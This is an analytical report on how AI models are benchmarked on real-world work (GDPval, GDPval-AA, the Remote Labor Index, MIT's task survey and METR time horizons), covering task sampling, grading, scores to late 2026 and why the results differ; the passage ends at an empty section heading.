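The automated grader agrees less with experts when it grades work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to prefer their own answers. It also cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example those that need internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as experimental and recommend human grading where possible.

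Disagreement between experts pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the worse piece of work with a fixed probability. Agreement of 71% then implies an error probability of about 18%, so a model whose work was better every time would still win only 82% of comparisons. The real effect is probably smaller when one piece of work is plainly better, because graders then agree more often. Some disagreement is also legitimate, since two competent lawyers can prefer different memos.

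### The 2025 results

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues called this "just over half" in the first version of the paper and corrected it to "just under half" in the final one.

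In a separate cost analysis, GDPval reports win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. These are the share of work that graders rated better than the human's. They exclude ties, so they are not directly comparable with Claude's 47.6%. GDPval describes the progress of OpenAI's models over time as roughly linear.

All the models had low win rates in some sectors, while several came close to parity with the experts in some occupations. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other kind of deliverable except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, although win rates there were low overall. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that file type may not be the cause of these differences, because the occupations that produce plain text tend to differ from those that produce slides or spreadsheets.

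A model can produce usable work and still lose to a human expert, so its win rate doesn't measure how often it succeeds. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the most common rating was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts judged GPT-5's work to be better than the human's.

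Presentation also matters a lot. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points with a prompt telling it to check its files for layout errors and another copy of GPT-5 choosing the best of four runs. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Bad formatting is a real fault in office work, but part of the gap between models in 2025 came from faults that a page of instructions could reduce.

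**Task length.** Win rates were highest on tasks that take a human up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The overall win rate therefore depends on whether tasks are weighted equally or by hours, as in the worked example earlier. The longest task in the full set takes 605 hours, which is about 5% of the total hours, but it is less than 0.1% of the tasks.

The same pattern affects OpenAI's estimate of the time that models save. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

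model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where *w* is the win rate. On average, a human takes 404 minutes and the review takes 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, the whole process is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o it is slower than working alone, at 0.87 times the speed. These estimates use average values of *w* and human time, but if models win less often on long tasks, the human ends up redoing more hours than the averages imply. For example, take a one-hour task with a 60% win rate and a 13-hour task with a 20% win rate. The averages are seven hours and 40%, which leave the human 4.2 hours of work per task. Calculated task by task, it is 5.4 hours. The published speed-ups are therefore somewhat too high, though Patwardhan and colleagues also name a bias in the other direction. When they model repeated attempts, they assume that later ones are no more likely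 to succeed, although a user would probably improve the prompt.

**Shorter prompts.** GDPval tasks state nearly everything the worker needs. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified and about 8% as underspecified. Real requests often leave people to work out what to do and where the data is. To test the effect of this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates cannot be compared with the main results.

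Neither the short prompt nor the long one quite matches a workplace. An employee who gets a one-line request usually knows the client, the previous report and whom to ask. The short prompt gives a model none of this knowledge, while the long prompt supplies all of it, already selected. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are not interactive and say they are working on interactive versions.

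### GDPval-AA and scores in late 2026

The models in the 2025 results are now several generations old, but Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has tested many newer ones on the 220 public tasks. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives each model a command line and a web browser, then compares the models' work with one another's. The table below shows some of the leading scores in November 2026. The last column is calculated on the usual Elo scale from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

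| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Expected score against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1866 | ±26 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Kimi) | 1856 | ±27 | 81% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1809 | ±24 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1733 | ±24 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1730 | ±18 | 68% |

The first three are too close to rank. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries.

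Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the ratings are calculated. A model gets up to 250 turns to finish a task. One of three AI judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) grades each comparison without being told which models produced the work. Early comparisons are spread evenly over tasks and opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are the most informative. A statistical model then finds the ratings that best explain all the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side and fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

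Ratings from different versions are not comparable. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on the previous version, but the same model has 1730 on the current one. Claude Opus 5.5 has a current rating of 1866, so it is 136 points ahead and should win about 69% of their comparisons. Comparing its 1866 with the older 1861 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made almost no progress.

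In June 2026, version 2 of Artificial Analysis's GDPval AA tied the rating scale to human work. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, objected that the test relied on AI judges and that the human rating was unclear, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). The current version avoids the unclear human rating by fixing a model's rating instead, so its scores no longer show how a model compares with a professional.

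Using a panel of three judges partly addresses the first objection. The original version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On a different benchmark, of legal work, Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel for favouritism towards the judges' own model families and found very little. But judges from different companies can still share a preference, such as for long or tidy documents, which the panel would then consistently reward. The best check would be to measure the panel's agreement with human experts on these 220 tasks, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for their automated grader.

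Whether GDPval is near its ceiling depends on the measure. A win rate against a fixed human expert cannot exceed 100%, and it would probably level off below that because experts disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the measure has no upper limit because a tester can replace the human baseline with ever stronger models. GDPval-AA does something close to this and still separates models well, with the top entry 136 points above the fifteenth. But a model with a rating of 1866 could beat human experts 60% of the time or 95% of the time. Only new human grading could show how much further the win rate against professionals could rise.

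There are other signs that the test is ageing. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) called GDPval-AA its primary metric for general agentic performance. By November it had left the test out of its main index. AA-Briefcase, its own test of longer projects, now has the largest weight in the index's knowledge work section. Since the 220 GDPval tasks are public, developers can practise on them. In September, Artificial Analysis said it was keeping a larger share of its test data private to make the results harder for laboratories to game.

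### Whether the profile is smoother than an exam's

Exam-style tests often show a model doing very well on one kind of question and badly on a similar one. GDPval's design should make a model's performance profile look smoother, partly for reasons unrelated to the model. Most of its tasks combine several skills, so strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. For example, a model that misreads charts but writes well gets one verdict on a whole report. Disagreement between graders also moves high and low win rates towards the middle.

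On the other hand, the small number of tasks per occupation makes the profile look more uneven. Suppose a model's true win rate were 47.6% in all 44 occupations, but its chance of winning varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess). With five tasks per occupation, the 44 measured rates would typically range from about 18% to 77% by chance alone. With thirty, the gap between the lowest and highest rates would shrink to about 24 points, but the human-graded results cover only the gold subset.

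In some occupations, every model had a low win rate. This may reflect a real weakness, but all the models did the same five tasks and were compared with the same human work, so tasks that happened to be hard for AI or an exceptionally good professional would have lowered every model's win rate. A second set of tasks from different writers in the same occupation would show whether the low win rates persist.

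GDPval does have one advantage over exams for judging whether a model's profile is jagged, which depends on a comparison with human skill. A win rate makes that comparison on every task, so if a task is hard for everyone, the human's work suffers too. A low exam mark on one topic may only mean that the questions were harder. Professionals also find long tasks harder, but the models fell further behind them on these tasks, so the fall in win rates is good evidence of an uneven profile. This result is also less affected by chance than the occupational ones, because it groups the 220 tasks into a few bands instead of 44 small sets.

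Patwardhan and colleagues did not compare GDPval's profile with any exam's. The profile is probably smoother across occupations than a set of exam scores would be, because each task mixes skills. But it is clearly uneven across task lengths, which an exam of short questions could not have shown.

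## Remote Labor Index: completed freelance projects

Professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, modelling them on work they had done. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) instead uses finished projects, most of which a client had ordered and paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's.

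### How the projects entered the test

Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's 64 job categories to represent the range of remote work. They rejected O\*NET because it describes the continuing duties of long-term employees, while a freelance project is a self-contained purchase. They then excluded categories that did not suit a standardised test, including physical work (such as local photography), work whose results take months to show (such as search-engine optimisation), and work that needs contact with the client (such as tutoring). They also excluded teamwork and anything that graders could not open in a web browser, such as desktop software.

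Mazeika and colleagues posted a job advertisement for each of the remaining categories (43 by one count in the paper, 45 by another) and hired 358 freelancers with verified accounts to sell samples of past work. The freelancers had on average worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364 on Upwork. They submitted 550 projects and received an average of $41 for each. The researchers discarded projects that were incomplete, needed interaction or used formats that graders could not view, and replaced client names with invented ones. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories.

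Some of the 240 projects came from outside the 550. The team found 33 on the web and asked their creators for permission, and got seven more by commissioning work or looking outside Upwork's categories. Adding the 207 from the main route gives 247, so the team probably counted seven projects twice.

Nobody drew the RLI projects at random from a list of Upwork jobs, so Scale AI's claim at the launch that they represent "a true distribution" of self-contained, valuable tasks is too strong. The evidence that they are representative is good for the length of the work. Mazeika and colleagues looked up 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers and found that the average time matched RLI's. The evidence is weaker for the type of work, because they estimated Upwork's mix by having a language model classify the names of the categories, so a category with a few jobs counted as much as one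 with thousands. They acknowledge that the mix of actual jobs leans more towards software.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which "would not provide much information to include". This resembles adversarial filtering, although they did not remove individual projects from other categories for being too easy. Suppose that writing made up 10% of freelance projects and that a model could complete 60% of them (both figures are invented). Including writing projects would raise a score of 2.5% by 5.8 percentage points, to 8.3%, but would raise a score of 41.3% by only 1.9 points, to 43.2%. The exclusion therefore probably distorted the launch results much more than it distorts current ones.

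### What a few large projects do to the average

The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. A few very large projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the means. The freelancers reported these figures, and some prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. Prices are missing for 5% of the projects and times for 16%.

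RLI's main metric, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects that an AI completes at least as well as the human did. It counts every project equally. Mazeika and colleagues also report dollars earned, the total price of the projects that an AI completed, out of a possible $143,991. The cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most 16% of that total, about as much as the $22,500 project alone. Completing that project would add 16 percentage points to a dollar-weighted score but only 0.4 to the automation rate.

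At launch, Manus, the best agent, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects but earned $858 and $1,280, respectively. At higher completion rates, the share of the money earned could vary much more. A model that completed the 99 cheapest of the 240 projects (41.3%) would earn at most 14% of the money, while one that completed the 99 most expensive would earn at least 73%.

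Savings estimates also depend on whether projects are weighted equally or by cost. Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of a set of projects when the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, instead describes a saving averaged over projects. If an AI does a $100 project for $2 and fails a $10,000 one, the average saving is 49%, but the buyer's total bill falls by about 1%.

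### How graders decide

Three graders judge each piece of AI work. Each grader reads the brief, studies the freelancer's work and then inspects the AI's. The AI's work gets a 1 if it falls short of the freelancer's and a reasonable client would not accept it. It gets a 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and the client would accept it, and a 3 if it is also better overall. The work counts as a success if at least two graders give it a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also told graders to overlook any minor flaw in the AI's work that the freelancer's work also contained.

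The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. The team's own checks are more informative. It re-examined every success, so false passes should be rare. Two of the researchers also regraded 50 randomly chosen pieces of work to look for false failures and found none, but a sample of this size cannot rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%. The true rate at launch in October 2025 could thus have been several points higher than the best score of 2.5%, though still low.

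Pass-or-fail scoring gives a nearly finished building model the same score as an empty folder. To measure progress below the pass mark, graders also compare pairs of AI deliverables. If at least one fails the project, they choose mainly by which is closer to something a client would accept. If both succeed, they choose by overall quality. A statistical model converts these choices into Elo ratings, with the human baseline fixed at 1,000 and the same 400-point scale as in GDPval-AA.

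At launch the ratings ran from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, so Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings clearly separate the two agents, even though Gemini had completed two projects and Manus six. They are less reliable for comparing agents with the human. Manus's rating implies that it should beat the human 5.6% of the time, but graders judged its work at least as good on only 2.5% of projects.

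Grading by hand is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. In its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), the judge matched the human pass rate of 3.3% on the older models used to calibrate it. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while they had passed 8.3%. A judge can go wrong on projects like one in which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, because only somebody who opened the 3D file would notice the problem. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly. GDPval-AA also relies on AI judges, but only to rank models against one another.

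### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents for the launch. Manus had the highest success rate at 2.5%, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1%, GPT-5 at 1.7%, ChatGPT agent at 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.8%. The most common faults were poor quality (46% of deliverables) and missing parts (36%), and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, reports, data collection and interactive charts.

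By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports much higher scores still from the 10 November leaderboard. The last column below is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21.3% | 51 |
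| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 17.9% | 43 |
| Gemini Argon 4 (Google) | 17.1% | 41 |

First place leads second by 48 projects, far too many to be due to chance, while second leads third by one. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. At 41.3%, the score can double only once more before it nears its ceiling. The hardest projects are still those with many files that must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house.

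The rise came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. At launch, most agents had a default limit of one hour, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, suspected that this setup understated what the models could do. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when needed and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, three quarters of the median project's price. The leaderboard still lists GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 with their original scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the rise came from the new setup.

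Freelance work is also changing while the 240 projects stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues report that clients ordered most of the projects with known dates within the previous five years. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork released the same day as the November leaderboard, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. If clients now do the simple jobs themselves with AI, a score on the old mix of projects will overstate how much of the remaining freelance work AI can do.

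### Why the score is so far from GDPval's

February 2026 offers the cleanest comparison, because Brand and Burnham collected the top scores on both tests that month.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Completed freelance projects | Tasks written by professionals |
| Usual output | Video, 3D models, images, audio | Office documents and other text |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
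| Success | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | Preferred to the expert's work, or tied |
| Best score | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

The gap also appears when one model is tested on both benchmarks, so it isn't caused by different models holding the two records. GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval comparisons and completed 2.5% of RLI projects, though it ran with less reasoning effort on RLI. Both figures count ties as successes. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% on RLI after the first improvements to the setup, so weak elicitation isn't the main reason either.

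The published data suggest that project length doesn't explain the 70-point gap between GDPval and RLI, even though RLI's projects take humans four times as long and GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by human hours, the newer models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased, so projects as short as a typical GDPval task were no easier for them than the rest. The evidence is thin, because Fable 5 had completed only 38 projects at that point and some have no recorded time, but only a very steep slope could explain a gap that large. If the pattern holds, the dollar-weighted score should also be closer to the automation rate than it was at launch, because long projects tend to cost more.

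The kind of work probably matters most. AI agents succeed on RLI projects that consist of writing a report or collecting data, which also make up much of GDPval. They fail on architecture, animation and games, where they have to look at a moving or three-dimensional result and correct it. Brand and Burnham also blame these failures on the models' general weakness with anything other than text. The available software made this worse, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the agents' Linux machines and the agents had to use less capable substitutes.

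However, the published data cannot separate the effect of the project population from that of file type. Architecture projects can hardly avoid drawings or 3D models, and RLI excludes the writing categories, which would have supplied plain documents for comparison. Mazeika and colleagues name the kinds of project that succeeded but do not give a success rate for each. With those rates, a researcher could compare RLI's reports and spreadsheets directly with GDPval's.

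The effect of the pass mark is unclear. RLI's graders know which work is the AI's and are warned in training about typical AI faults, while GDPval's graders see unlabelled files, which probably makes RLI stricter. But many of the deliverables that failed at launch would have failed under any rule, since more than a third of all deliverables were incomplete. Much of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was acceptable, so acceptability alone would not be a strict standard. RLI also counts acceptable work as a failure if it doesn't match the freelancer's. Measuring the effect of the pass mark would require grading the same deliverables under both rules.

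The freelancers' choices are the hardest cause to assess. A freelancer asked for a sample of past work will probably send a good one, which raises the standard the AI has to match. The matching times suggest that the freelancers didn't pick unusually long projects, but they don't show whether the work was unusually good. GDPval's professionals also chose what to submit, so this cause could explain the gap only if the freelancers were much more selective than they were. Scale AI could test this by picking jobs at random from each freelancer's Upwork history and asking to buy those instead. Some clients would refuse, but Scale AI could record the refusals.

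## The MIT survey of US job tasks, set against METR's time horizons

Success on the Remote Labor Index hardly changed with the length of a project, while win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured the effect of length across a much wider range of work. US workers rated more than 60,000 AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, and longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that success on software tasks drops steeply as they get longer, and its *time horizon* measure depends on that drop.

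If success falls steeply with task length, each better model nearly always completes a band of tasks that earlier models nearly always failed. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves". If success barely changes with length, each better model succeeds slightly more often on tasks of every length, a pattern they call "rising tides".

### From O\*NET statements to rated answers

Mertens and colleagues started their sampling frame with 18,786 O\*NET task statements, which is close to a full list of what US workers do. They had GPT-4 estimate whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each task takes, and kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) that passed. This removed mostly physical work. The threshold is low (a well-known earlier study used 50%), so many tasks that are only partly text-based stayed in.

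A statement such as "assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" is too general for anyone to attempt, so GPT-5 wrote six concrete versions of each task, called instances, each about 150 words long. One scheduling instance describes a 150-room hotel with a wedding on Saturday, two absent housekeepers, a broken guest lift and a limit of 760 labour hours. GPT-5 also checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the O\*NET task, required only text as output and contained all the necessary information. Mertens and colleagues dropped the 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid instances.

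The study tested 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each ran with the same prompt, default settings, and a limit of 700 words per answer.

The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. Each rater picked a task from a list for that occupation, confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative (or got a different one), and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and reflects how a hypothetical manager would see the answer. A 1 means starting from scratch, 4 to 6 means useful after editing, and 7 means usable without edits. An 8 means as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 means better than that. Raters also reported how long the task takes a person. After quality checks, Mertens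 and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances. The sample is closer to a probability sample of US work than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because its tasks come from a fixed list rather than from professionals' submissions. But which eligible tasks were included depended on who uses Prolific and which task they picked. Each task also counts once or twice regardless of how many people do it or how often, so the overall success rate is not a share of working hours.

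The screening also selects tasks, but in the opposite direction from adversarial filtering, because it removes those that GPT-4 predicted language models would be useless for.

### A nearly flat success-duration curve

Mertens and colleagues count an answer as a success if it scores 7 or more. They then fit a *success-duration curve*, which relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a human:

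P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

Here *T* is the human time in minutes, α sets the height of the curve and β its slope. The log-odds of success, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), change linearly with the logarithm of task time. For the pooled data, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27, so each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.27. By this curve, the models succeed on 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks.

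Task lengths vary enough that a steep slope would be visible. The median task takes 2.75 hours, 10% take half an hour or less, and 10% take 25 hours or more.

Averaged over all models and tasks, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The slope is similar at the two higher standards, −0.26 and −0.21. The averages understate what AI could do by late 2026, because they include models from 2023 and none from after August 2025.

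### Success by job family

Mertens and colleagues report success rates for 22 job families. Wang and colleagues audited 43 agent benchmarks and found that together they covered 13. The table shows six of the 22.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average human time | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (0.19) |
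| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | 0.05 (0.18) |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (0.20) |

Among the job families, installation and repair has the highest success rate and legal work the lowest. The 19-point gap between them is small for jobs this varied. Computing, where most agent benchmarks concentrate, is in the lower half.

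The 69.0% for repair work, the highest of any job family, covers paperwork, planning and advice, because the screening removed tasks that consist mainly of handling equipment. Each family also has its own raters, and lawyers may be stricter than mechanics. The legal result is based on about 120 instances and has a margin of error of at least four points either way.

The narrow range is also partly due to the text-only rule. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer work than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. The Remote Labor Index has many visual projects, and AI agents fail most of them. A survey limited to text prompts and text answers does not measure this weakness, so its capability profile will look smoother than that of all computer-based work.

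The slopes differ more than the success rates do. In half of the 22 families the slope is significantly negative, from −0.14 to −0.39, and in the other half it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most families in the second group have few ratings. The legal slope of 0.07, for example, is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.5, so length may still affect success on legal work.

### Older and newer models

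When Mertens and colleagues split the models by release date, the curves for 2023–24 and 2025 had almost identical slopes (−0.27 and −0.28), and the newer models were about 0.36 higher in log-odds. Calculated from the published coefficients, the newer group's success rate was about nine points higher at both one hour (66% against 58%) and ten hours (60% against 51%). Models with more than 100 billion parameters, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their slope was steeper (−0.32 against −0.23).

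The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this continued, the best models would reach 88% to 97% on most of the survey's tasks by 2030. The first version of the study, from April 2026, had about 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

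### How METR picks its tasks and fits a horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time human experts need. It does not measure how long a model can work by itself. Through most of 2026, METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks come from HCAST (software tasks with human timings), RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) and a set of short software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with complete instructions and automatic scoring.

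METR's suite isn't drawn from a list of work, as the MIT survey is from O\*NET. In its January post, METR calls the distribution its tasks come from "not super well-defined". It says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and acknowledges that this may cause selection bias. METR adds tasks mainly to keep up with better models, and the additions tend to be long. The long tasks in the suite may therefore be harder for AI than typical software work of the same length, which would make the curve steeper.

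METR usually times a task by hiring experts, who have about five years' experience on average, and taking the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If there are no usable timings, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The experts do not know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight.

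METR then fits a separate curve for each model. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope (positive here, although success falls with length). A task counts for less if it belongs to a large family. The length at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is then

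h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a model with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025, nearly fits this case, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out.

Each curve depends on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four, and that the fitted curve fits neither result well. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, on the smaller suite it used before Time Horizon 1.1. Time Horizon 1.1 has more tasks but still lacks very long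 ones, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### How much steeper METR's curves are

The table below gives success rates from the fitted curves. The METR columns are calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons of two Anthropic models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

| Human time | 41 models, MIT survey | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR | Claude Opus 4.6, METR |
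|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 50% | 81% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 9% | 53% |

As task length increases from six minutes to ten hours, success falls by 12 percentage points in the MIT survey. On METR's tasks, it falls by 82 points for Sonnet 3.7 and 42 points for Opus 4.6. The predicted success rate on METR's ten-hour tasks rises from 9% for Sonnet 3.7 to 53% for Opus 4.6, released about a year later, which is the "crashing wave" pattern. On the survey's ten-hour tasks, the newer group of models gained nine points.

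Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's 2025 data and report a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own survey. The gap is probably larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is about 2 per tenfold increase, or seven times the survey's slope. Mertens and colleagues may have fitted one curve to all of METR's models together, which gives a flatter slope than fitting each model separately because strong models succeed at task lengths where weak ones fail. In the survey, fitting each model separately makes little difference.

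The survey's curve is so flat that a time horizon is hardly usable. The pooled curve, which mixes models including some from 2023, implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds, far shorter than any task in the data. When METR extended its method to other benchmarks, it left out of its main analysis any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. The survey's slope is about 0.08, so it would not qualify. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed the slope of its own suite. Because METR either excluded flat curves or assumed steep ones, its comparison across domains gives no evidence that success falls steeply as tasks get longer outside software.

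Speed comparisons based on horizons are misleading for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. METR's (2026) announcement of its enlarged suite gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since GPT-2. Progress in the survey looks more than twice as fast because success there falls only slowly with task length, so a small rise in success rates lengthens the horizon a lot. Measured in log-odds of success, the best models in the survey gain about 0.4 a year, while METR's trend and average slope imply about 1.1. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

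### Subject matter and length of instructions

Neither METR's focus on software nor its inclusion of very short tasks explains the difference in slope. The survey's slope for computer and mathematical jobs is −0.29, close to its overall slope, with a margin of error of about 0.12. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

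The way GPT-5 wrote the instances probably explains more. An instance has about 150 words and an answer at most 700, whether the task takes a person five minutes or a week. One four-hour task is to prepare a presentation of 10 to 12 slides on a software project. A person would spend much of that time building the slides, but the models could only return text. A one-week task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for factory staff, and the prompt already supplies the budget, the constraints and the list of required parts. The model's version leaves out much of what makes such work long for a person, so a task's length is a weaker sign of difficulty in the survey than in an office.

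Raters can also check short tasks more strictly than long ones, which would flatten the curve. One five-minute task asks for three restaurant bills, and an answer failed because it charged $6 instead of $3 for half of a discounted plate of calamari. But nobody can check in a few minutes whether a leadership programme would produce good managers.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained prompts leave out files, software and repeated contact with other people. They argue that the 700-word limit should, if anything, have hurt long tasks and made the curve steeper, and note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. This is a fair point about the word limit, but it does not address how much of the task the prompt leaves for the model to do.

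### Chained steps

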